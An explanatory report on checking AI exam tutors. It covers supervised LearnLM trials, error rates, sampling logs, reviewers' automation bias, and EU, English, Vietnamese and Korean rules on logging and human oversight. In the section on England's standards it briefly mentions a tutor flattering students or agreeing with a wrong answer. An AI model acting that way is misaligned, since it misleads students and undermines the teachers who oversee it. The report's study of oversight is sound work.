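Tutors approved 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure is 76.4 percent if it includes drafts where they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Of the 926 edits, 44.3 percent adjusted the pace, typically by letting a student move on after finding the answer. Another 33.6 percent improved factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5 percent changed the tone.

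After the trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 edited drafts and found no harmful content and five factual errors, a rate of 0.5 percent. The LearnLM Team and Eedi report the errors as 0.1 percent of all drafts, but that figure is a minimum because the review left out drafts that tutors had approved without changes, which may also contain errors.

Most of the five errors were mistakes about the question or the conversation. One draft treated option D as "certain" when it was "impossible". Another gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. That correction changed only one character, so the 76.4 percent of drafts with little or no editing include at least one mathematical error.

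To estimate how much tutor time sessions take, six tutors later handled simulated sessions while six others played students. Supervised sessions took longer, 5.1 minutes against 3.9, but tutors could run 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. Each tutor could therefore handle about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, at a cost of £0.86 per session instead of £1.00. The simulation counted sessions when a tutor could no longer cope, so tutors shouldn't be expected to keep up that pace all day.

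At 41 sessions an hour and about eight messages per session, the tutor has roughly 11 seconds per message. The model costs less than half a penny per session, and almost all the remaining cost is the tutor's time.

### What supervision hides

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* interpreted the trial as suggesting that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial cannot show this because LearnLM did not work on its own in any group.

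Students received the edited conversation, and few conversations can have been LearnLM's work alone. If edits fell independently on 25.6 percent of messages, the chance that a session of eight messages needed none would be

$$0.744^8 \approx 0.09.$$

Edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, which would leave more of the other sessions unedited than if the edits were spread evenly. But an unsupervised tutor would most need help in the difficult sessions.

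The count of five factual errors is a poor measure of what supervision contributed. Nobody can estimate the unsupervised result by putting the original drafts back, because a student who received a different message would have replied differently, and the rest of the conversation would have changed. Tutors also described students losing interest when LearnLM kept questioning them after they had understood. Without a tutor to stop the questioning, some of those students would presumably have left the session.

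AI tutors may still do well without supervision. In the GRE study by Northcutt and colleagues, AI tutors talked live with adult students and produced gains close to those of human tutors. But results elsewhere vary. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an AI tutor that seemed to help struggling middle school students and an AI assistant that lowered college students' grades.

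Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a second trial, in which each student stays in one group for a whole term and takes an independent standardised test. This will show whether gains last longer than a day. Eedi's *Launched* gives the final size as 1,525 students in ten schools. It also confirms that a human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups, so the trial will not show how the AI tutor performs without that review.

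### What a sample of the log can find

Few schools can supervise every message, so many will rely on reading some of them afterwards. If a share $p$ of messages contain an error and errors fall at random, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance, a teacher must read

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

messages, rounded up. This assumes that the teacher recognises every error. If the teacher notices only half of them, the number roughly doubles.

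| Error rate | Messages to read if the teacher notices every error | If the teacher notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in the Munich mock exam | 42 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1%, as in the LearnLM audit | 2,995 | 5,990 |

At 30 seconds a message, reading 42 messages takes 21 minutes and reading 2,995 takes about 25 hours. Reading randomly chosen messages is therefore a practical way to discover that a tutor is bad, but finding the remaining faults in a good tutor this way is very slow.

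A teacher who reads a sample of 100 messages and finds nothing wrong can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only an error rate above about 3 percent. In a system that sends 50,000 messages a day, an error rate of 3 percent would mean 1,500 faulty messages a day.

Errors usually cluster within exercises, so a few feedback texts from every exercise are a better sample for a teacher to check than the same total number drawn at random from the whole exam. In Munich, nearly half the students received the same wrong explanation in one exercise. Reading five feedback texts on that exercise would have revealed the error about 97 percent of the time, whereas 42 texts drawn from the whole exam might have included only one from it.

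Some failures, such as a skipped teaching step, show up only when someone reads the conversation from the start. Skipped steps are the most common failure in EduWild's teacher-configured chatbots.

### Better targets for review

Three groups of records deserve a teacher's attention first: disputed answers, questions on which solvers disagree, and new items.

In the GRE study, a teacher checking every answer that students disputed would have reviewed 24 of every thousand mathematics answers. Since few students complain about getting credit they didn't earn, a teacher should also check some of the answers that the tutor accepted.

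Teachers can find faults before any student does by checking questions on which solvers disagree. Suppose a developer has 1,000 new questions, 20 of them with wrong keys. An independent solver disagrees with the key on 60 questions, including 15 of the 20. A teacher who checks those 60 would find 15 wrong keys, while a random 60 would contain about one. The advantage is large whenever the solver is fairly good. Some random checks are still necessary because the solver made the same mistake as the key on the other five questions.

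*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) describes a traffic-light system for reviewing AI-generated items. A human reviews items with a confidence score between about 0.60 and 0.89, and items on which the generating and checking models disagree. The system rejects or rewrites anything below 0.60. Confidence is a weaker signal than disagreement, because a model that has overlooked a detail in a question may still be quite sure of its answer. Before relying on these thresholds, a developer should check how often items above 0.89 are wrong.

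New items need checking because they have no record of student answers. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how the Duolingo English Test, a language exam with AI-generated questions, checks its items. Human reviewers check each new item, then a pilot measures its difficulty and discrimination. After release, the quality programme monitors items for wrong options that behave like second correct answers, and for changes in difficulty or response time. An exam tutor could do the same with a shared question bank and send any item with unusual results back to a teacher.

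Teachers' past edits are a less useful guide to which feedback is wrong. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which AI-written feedback teachers would change. The best model had an AUC of 0.75, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.77. Teachers tended to edit longer messages, shortening them from 48 words to 41 on average, so a tool trained on these edits would partly learn to find long messages instead of wrong ones.

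### How well teachers notice errors

All of this depends on teachers recognising errors. The 117 teachers studied by Borchers and colleagues sent 77.8 percent of 1,349 AI drafts unchanged, and 57 of them never edited any. Some of those 57 may have handled only a few good drafts, while others may have stopped reading closely. The researchers did not check the drafts for errors, so their data cannot separate the two groups. The same doubt applies to LearnLM's 74.4 percent, although its tutors had instructions to send only what they would be happy to write themselves.

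Experiments with planted errors provide clearer evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work already marked 5 out of 10. A list beside the work showed which of its five answers were right. The fair mark was either 8 or 2, depending on the version. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

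When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. When the 5 was too generous, the average gap was 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

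The more worrying result for a school may be that the marks were far from fair under either label. Teachers only had to count the right answers on a list, yet many stayed close to the mark they were shown. A teacher handling a student's complaint should therefore mark the answer before seeing the tutor's mark.

The effect of the AI label was significant among teachers who were confident with technology, but not among science and mathematics teachers. The differences between groups are uncertain, but a school should not assume that its most enthusiastic AI users make the best reviewers.

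Explanations can make an AI's wrong verdict more persuasive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether messages praising a student followed good practice. The AI's verdict was wrong on four messages in every 20. The table shows how often tutors misjudged those four, and their average time per message across all messages.

| What the tutor saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Time per message |
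|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 52% | 6.7 seconds |
| AI verdict | 66% | 5.9 seconds |
| AI verdict and written reasons | 75% | 10.3 seconds |
| AI verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 11.1 seconds |

The AI's written reasons took more time to read and led tutors to follow more bad advice. Tutors judged 70 percent of all messages correctly without AI and 73 percent with its reasons, while the AI alone judged 80 percent correctly. They accepted many of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct verdicts. Judging praise is more subjective than checking algebra, where a reviewer can work out the answer, but a reviewer who reads a fluent solution first may never do so.

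Warning teachers that an AI tutor can be wrong is easy and may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an experiment whose participants were not teachers, 93 percent of people who knew that the AI could be wrong reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the rest. These figures are for noticing that there were errors, which is easier than finding each one.

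A better safeguard is to test the reviewers. Von Davier and colleagues describe putting items with known properties into the review queue to see how accurately each reviewer judges them. A reviewer who passes everything may need more training. A developer could also plant faulty items to estimate how many real faults remain. If a teacher catches 15 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is about 75 percent. If the same teacher finds 30 real faults, there were probably about 40 in total, so about ten are still in the bank. Planted faults tend to be easier to spot than natural ones, so the true number left may be higher. The system must remove the planted items before release.

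### Whether review should be mandatory

In *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), seven of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong. This is an argument for having teachers approve everything, because if the student and the automatic checks both miss a mistake, only a teacher can still stop it. VeriMath's rejection rate suggests that teachers stop many mistakes.

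The objection to teacher oversight is that checking uses up the time schools adopt these tools to save. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research showing that shifting from producing work to evaluating it can erode productivity gains. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025) summarises interviews by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson with 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia, all experienced with AI tools. The teachers described checking, adjusting, rejecting and rewriting the tools' output.

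AI can still save teachers some time when they review its output. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that teachers who prepared lessons with AI spent less time planning without any loss of quality. Those teachers presumably read the material before using it. The amount of time saved after review depends mostly on how many students benefit from each check.

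Suppose a teacher needs five minutes to review each draft question and approves 57 percent of them, as in VeriMath. Producing a bank of 500 approved questions would take about 73 hours of review, or 146 staff hours if two teachers checked every draft. Schools could share that work, and every student could use the same bank. Live supervision can't be reused in this way because each conversation needs its own review. If 1,000 students each exchanged 50 messages a day with the AI tutor, reviewing them at 11 seconds each would take 153 hours every day, or about 19 human tutors working eight-hour shifts.

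A bank cannot include the hint a student needs after an unexpected mistake, and the tutors supervising LearnLM mostly corrected its pace, clarity and tone, which no one can approve in advance. This is a good reason to supervise a new AI tutor's first weeks, or its sessions with struggling students, but it doesn't justify paying 19 tutors to watch routine practice indefinitely.

Another objection is that teachers who are required to approve material may start clicking without reading it. The school is then left with the errors and a record that a teacher approved them. Making review optional would not help, since a teacher who clicks without reading is unlikely to volunteer for more review. Planting errors to test reviewers and adding a second reviewer both address the problem directly, but they raise the cost. A developer can afford these checks far more easily for a shared bank than for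 live messages.

Whatever the law requires, it makes sense to require teacher approval for every question and solution in the bank, and to have teachers review a sample of conversations and any that show warning signs. When a student photographs a homework question at ten in the evening, no teacher is available to check the tutor's answer, so the tutor should tell the student that no teacher has checked it.

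## What laws and school standards require

Neither the European Union nor England requires a teacher to approve every practice question. The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and most exam tutors will probably not qualify. England's standards do cover these tutors, but they mainly address children's safety and how much of the thinking a tutor does for a student.

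### The EU's test for education

The AI Act classifies a system by the use its developer intends. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes four in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. An exam tutor is most likely to fall under the second, which includes cases where the outcomes "are used to steer the learning process".

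Read literally, that covers any tutor that estimates mastery, because it evaluates what a student has learned and uses the result to choose the next exercise. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are narrower. They distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or closes a formal unit of teaching, from formative evaluation, which helps students improve while they are learning. Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if it contributes to a summative decision. The draft lists tutoring systems that give personalised feedback among the systems that should not be considered high-risk.

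The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guide draw the same line. A learning assistant that reports on each student at the end of a unit, with grades, weak areas and recommendations, is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding grades. A language app that students use by choice, and that leads to no credential, is not high-risk.

Applied to three versions of one exam tutor, the draft gives these results.

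| Version | Who uses the results | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Bought by a family | The student and parents | Not high-risk |
| Set by a school for practice | The teacher, to plan lessons | Not high-risk |
| Feeding school grades | The teacher, to decide or inform a grade | High-risk |

The same software could fall in any of the three rows. A teacher may use the tutor's report to decide what to teach next week, but if the school also intends the report to inform the term grade, the tutor falls in the last row. The same applies to intermediate grades that count towards the final one. In a country like Vietnam, where school marks count towards the graduation score, a tutor's practice marks could affect that score this way.

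A tutor that isn't used for grades could also be high-risk if a school relied on its mastery estimates to put students in beginner or advanced classes, because it would then fall under the entry on levels of education.

A high-risk tutor remains high-risk when a teacher is added, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't change the classification either. Under the draft, V-MATH's four agents would count as one system if together they influenced a grade.

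Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk. The draft's examples include a calculator that averages marks and a tool that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording. But a system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person. A mastery estimate comes close to that definition, so a tutor that keeps one and contributes to grades would have little chance of an exemption. A developer who claims an exemption must document the reasons before release and register the system.

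### Where the examples leave doubt

The draft is not entirely consistent about steering a student's learning. It says that evaluations of learning outcomes can be used to recommend remedial modules or move a student on to harder content, but three paragraphs later it excludes systems that adjust difficulty to a student's performance. A court could decide that the Act covers more systems than the draft says.

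The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI are not binding. According to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. The Commission should have issued final guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published the draft in May, and its *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed the guidelines as a draft in September.

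It is unclear whether the draft covers the family version. The draft excludes systems that students choose to use for "non-formal and informal learning", unless the system leads to a recognised credential. A tutor for a national exam follows the school curriculum, and students use it to get a credential. The sensible reading is that the exception applies only if the tutor's own assessment earns the credential, as when a language app issues a recognised certificate. The draft's education examples don't include an exam-revision app, and adding one would settle the question.

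Suppose a developer sells a school a tutor for practice only, and a teacher later starts counting its marks towards the term grade. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. The school could then be responsible for the technical documentation of software that it cannot inspect. A developer can reduce this risk by ruling out grading in the contract and by leaving practice marks out of exports to the school's gradebook.

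A tutor is harder to classify when a teacher reads its reports all term but never consults them when grading. The behavior of the Greek teachers who stayed close to a mark they had been shown suggests that the reports could still affect the grade. This influence would probably not make the tutor high-risk, because classification under the Act depends on the tutor's intended purpose.

### Logs and retention

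The rest of the high-risk rules divide duties between the provider, here the tutor's developer, and the deployer, here the school.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the developer and the school monitor the system. The Act lists the minimum information to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so the developer of an exam tutor has to work out which events to record.

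A developer might therefore record only the time of each session, the model version and any system errors, and argue that this is enough, although such a log would be useless for a recall.

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the developer to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the school for any logs it controls. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change this period.

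Six months is a short retention period for an exam tutor. The developer could delete a September log entry in March, about three months before a June exam. If it did, and a student discovered the faulty key in May, nobody could find the others who learned the same method in the autumn. The Articles also require the period to be appropriate to the system's purpose, which for a yearly exam supports keeping records until any appeals are over.

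### Human oversight

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For a tutor whose output counts towards grades, this means at least that a teacher can reverse a mark and withdraw a question. Article 26 adds that the school must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A teacher who has to ask the developer to correct a wrong mark would have little authority.

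The Act also requires two people to separately verify a result, but only for remote biometric identification, so one teacher is enough to verify a grade.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers are expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for this problem as unevenly divided between developers and deployers. Article 14 does not require testing reviewers with planted errors, which is a stronger safeguard than awareness.

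Article 26 also requires schools to monitor the tutor and tell students that it helps to decide their grades. If a school has reason to think the tutor presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. A single wrong answer key would probably not meet that test, but a fault that lowered a whole year group's grades might.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a tutor. Limante, in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, lists accuracy among the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, which the developer must declare in the instructions. This declaration would still be useful because V-MATH's designers, who published two different accuracies for the same past questions, would have to choose one and be able to defend it.

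### When the EU rules start

The high-risk rules for education apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set this date when it amended the Act, and cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready.

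A tutor on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, a tutor intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed. State schools may well count as public authorities, but a private school could keep an old system indefinitely. The transitional rule does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design. This could determine whether the rules apply to a system like V-MATH, whose designers made the model replaceable.

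Some rules already apply to tutors in every class. Students must know that they are dealing with an AI if this is not obvious. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Limante notes that the definition covers inferences from biometric data, so the ban would apply to a tutor that read frustration from a student's face but not to one that noticed the words "I give up" in a chat.

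### England's product safety standards

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, cover products deployed, marketed or made available for use in education, whether or not they affect grades. The standards are guidance for suppliers and schools, although they refer to laws on matters such as data protection. A school could write them into a contract. They do less for a family that buys a general-purpose chatbot for revision, unless the supplier also offers it to schools.

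Under the standards, a student-facing product should record prompts and responses. This goes further than Article 12 in one respect, because it specifies that the text itself be recorded. The system should also alert a responsible adult to harmful content and safeguarding concerns, such as when a student tries to reach prohibited material or discloses something that suggests abuse. These alerts do not cover academic errors such as a wrong integral.

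Teachers should also receive reports on cognitive offloading, showing how often students ask the tutor to do their thinking for them and how much of it the tutor does. Signs include revealing a full solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting a suggestion that completes most of the answer. These signs are imperfect, since a student might paste in working they typed elsewhere. A low rate may simply mean that students rarely ask the tutor for anything, as was true of many students in the Khanmigo trial.

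By default, a product should ask the student for a first step or an explanation of what they understand, start with hints, and give the full solution only after a genuine attempt. Reviewing prior knowledge is one of the few exceptions. The standards do not define a genuine attempt, so a developer has to decide whether typing "5" counts as one. They also discourage persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose, a fault that human tutors corrected in LearnLM's drafts.

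Suppliers should test new versions and models sufficiently before release, with a realistic range of users, and products should "consistently perform as intended". However, the required testing of new versions is for safety compliance, so a supplier could test a new model thoroughly for harmful content without checking whether it still rounds short answers correctly.

There should also be a formal complaints process that explains how to escalate and quickly resolve safety issues. The table shows how these provisions apply to the playground question, whose answer key is 4000.

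| Provision | What happens to the faulty key |
|---|---|
| Record prompts and responses | The log contains the wrong explanation |
| Alert a responsible adult | No alert, because nothing is harmful or private |
| Full solution only after an attempt | The student tries the question, then reads the wrong solution |
| Test new versions | The test may miss a fault in one question |
| Formal complaints mechanism | Helps only if the supplier also accepts complaints about mathematics |

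An AI tutor could therefore meet all these expectations and keep teaching the mistake. The standards set no accuracy threshold, and no provision requires a supplier to correct wrong teaching content or notify the students who received it.

Two broader provisions come closer. The first is that suppliers should not exaggerate what their products can do and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". A school could use this to ask for the question-by-question results behind an advertised accuracy figure. The second is that products should avoid flattery and unjustified confidence, which is relevant to a tutor that agrees with a wrong answer or insists on a faulty answer key.

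### How the English standards fit exam revision

Some safeguards need careful settings during exam season. The standards list night-time spikes in use and a sudden rise in requests for help among the signs of distress, but both are normal in the last week before an exam. If the system sends an alert for each one, a school's safeguarding lead could receive dozens and miss a student who is in distress.

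Products should have time limits that students cannot bypass, and a session that reaches the limit should stop until a teacher or administrator resets it. A one-hour limit would end a 90-minute mock exam 30 minutes early. Teachers can override a limit if they record a reason, but it would be simpler to set a longer limit for mock exams.

The privacy provisions could also hinder a recall. Data that a product collects to monitor students' emotional and personal engagement should be kept to the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and should not be used for anything else. A developer might therefore not be allowed to search that data for everyone who saw a faulty question. Storing the records needed for a recall separately, with error correction as one of their stated purposes, is safer.

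Suppliers also should not collect or store students' own written work for commercial purposes, including product improvement, without permission, which for a child must come from a parent or guardian. A page of working might be a student's intellectual property, though a number in an answer box is unlikely to be. The permission rule affects designs like V-MATH's case memory if they store students' work and use it to improve advice for other students.

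How the standards apply in practice is still being worked out. The department is working with the University of Oxford on an online collection of examples, and the university's *Call for Submissions* invites people to illustrate the standards with imagined products. A tutor that discovers an answer key is wrong would be a useful example.

### Vietnam and South Korea

The European rules would apply to V-MATH only if its developers offered it in Europe. In Vietnam, it comes under the Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Systems already in use in education when it took effect have until September 2027 to comply. The prime minister decides which systems are listed as high-risk, so the duties that apply to an exam tutor depend largely on whether that list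 covers tutoring or only formal assessment.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes the assessment of school students as a "high-impact" use. As in the EU, a tutor that contributes to school grades is therefore more likely to face the stricter duties than one a student uses at home to revise for the CSAT.

In March 2025 South Korea introduced official AI digital textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in some school years. The textbooks adapted exercises to each student's answers, much as an exam tutor does. In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified them as supplementary materials, which schools do not have to use.

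Complaints about the textbooks included factual errors, technical faults, extra work for teachers, privacy and screen time. The political dispute was also about cost and the speed of the introduction. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of how accurate the books were. It also weakened checks on reliability, because supplementary materials do not go through the state's textbook screening. A school that still wants to use one of the books has to rely more on its own checks and on whatever evidence the publisher provides.
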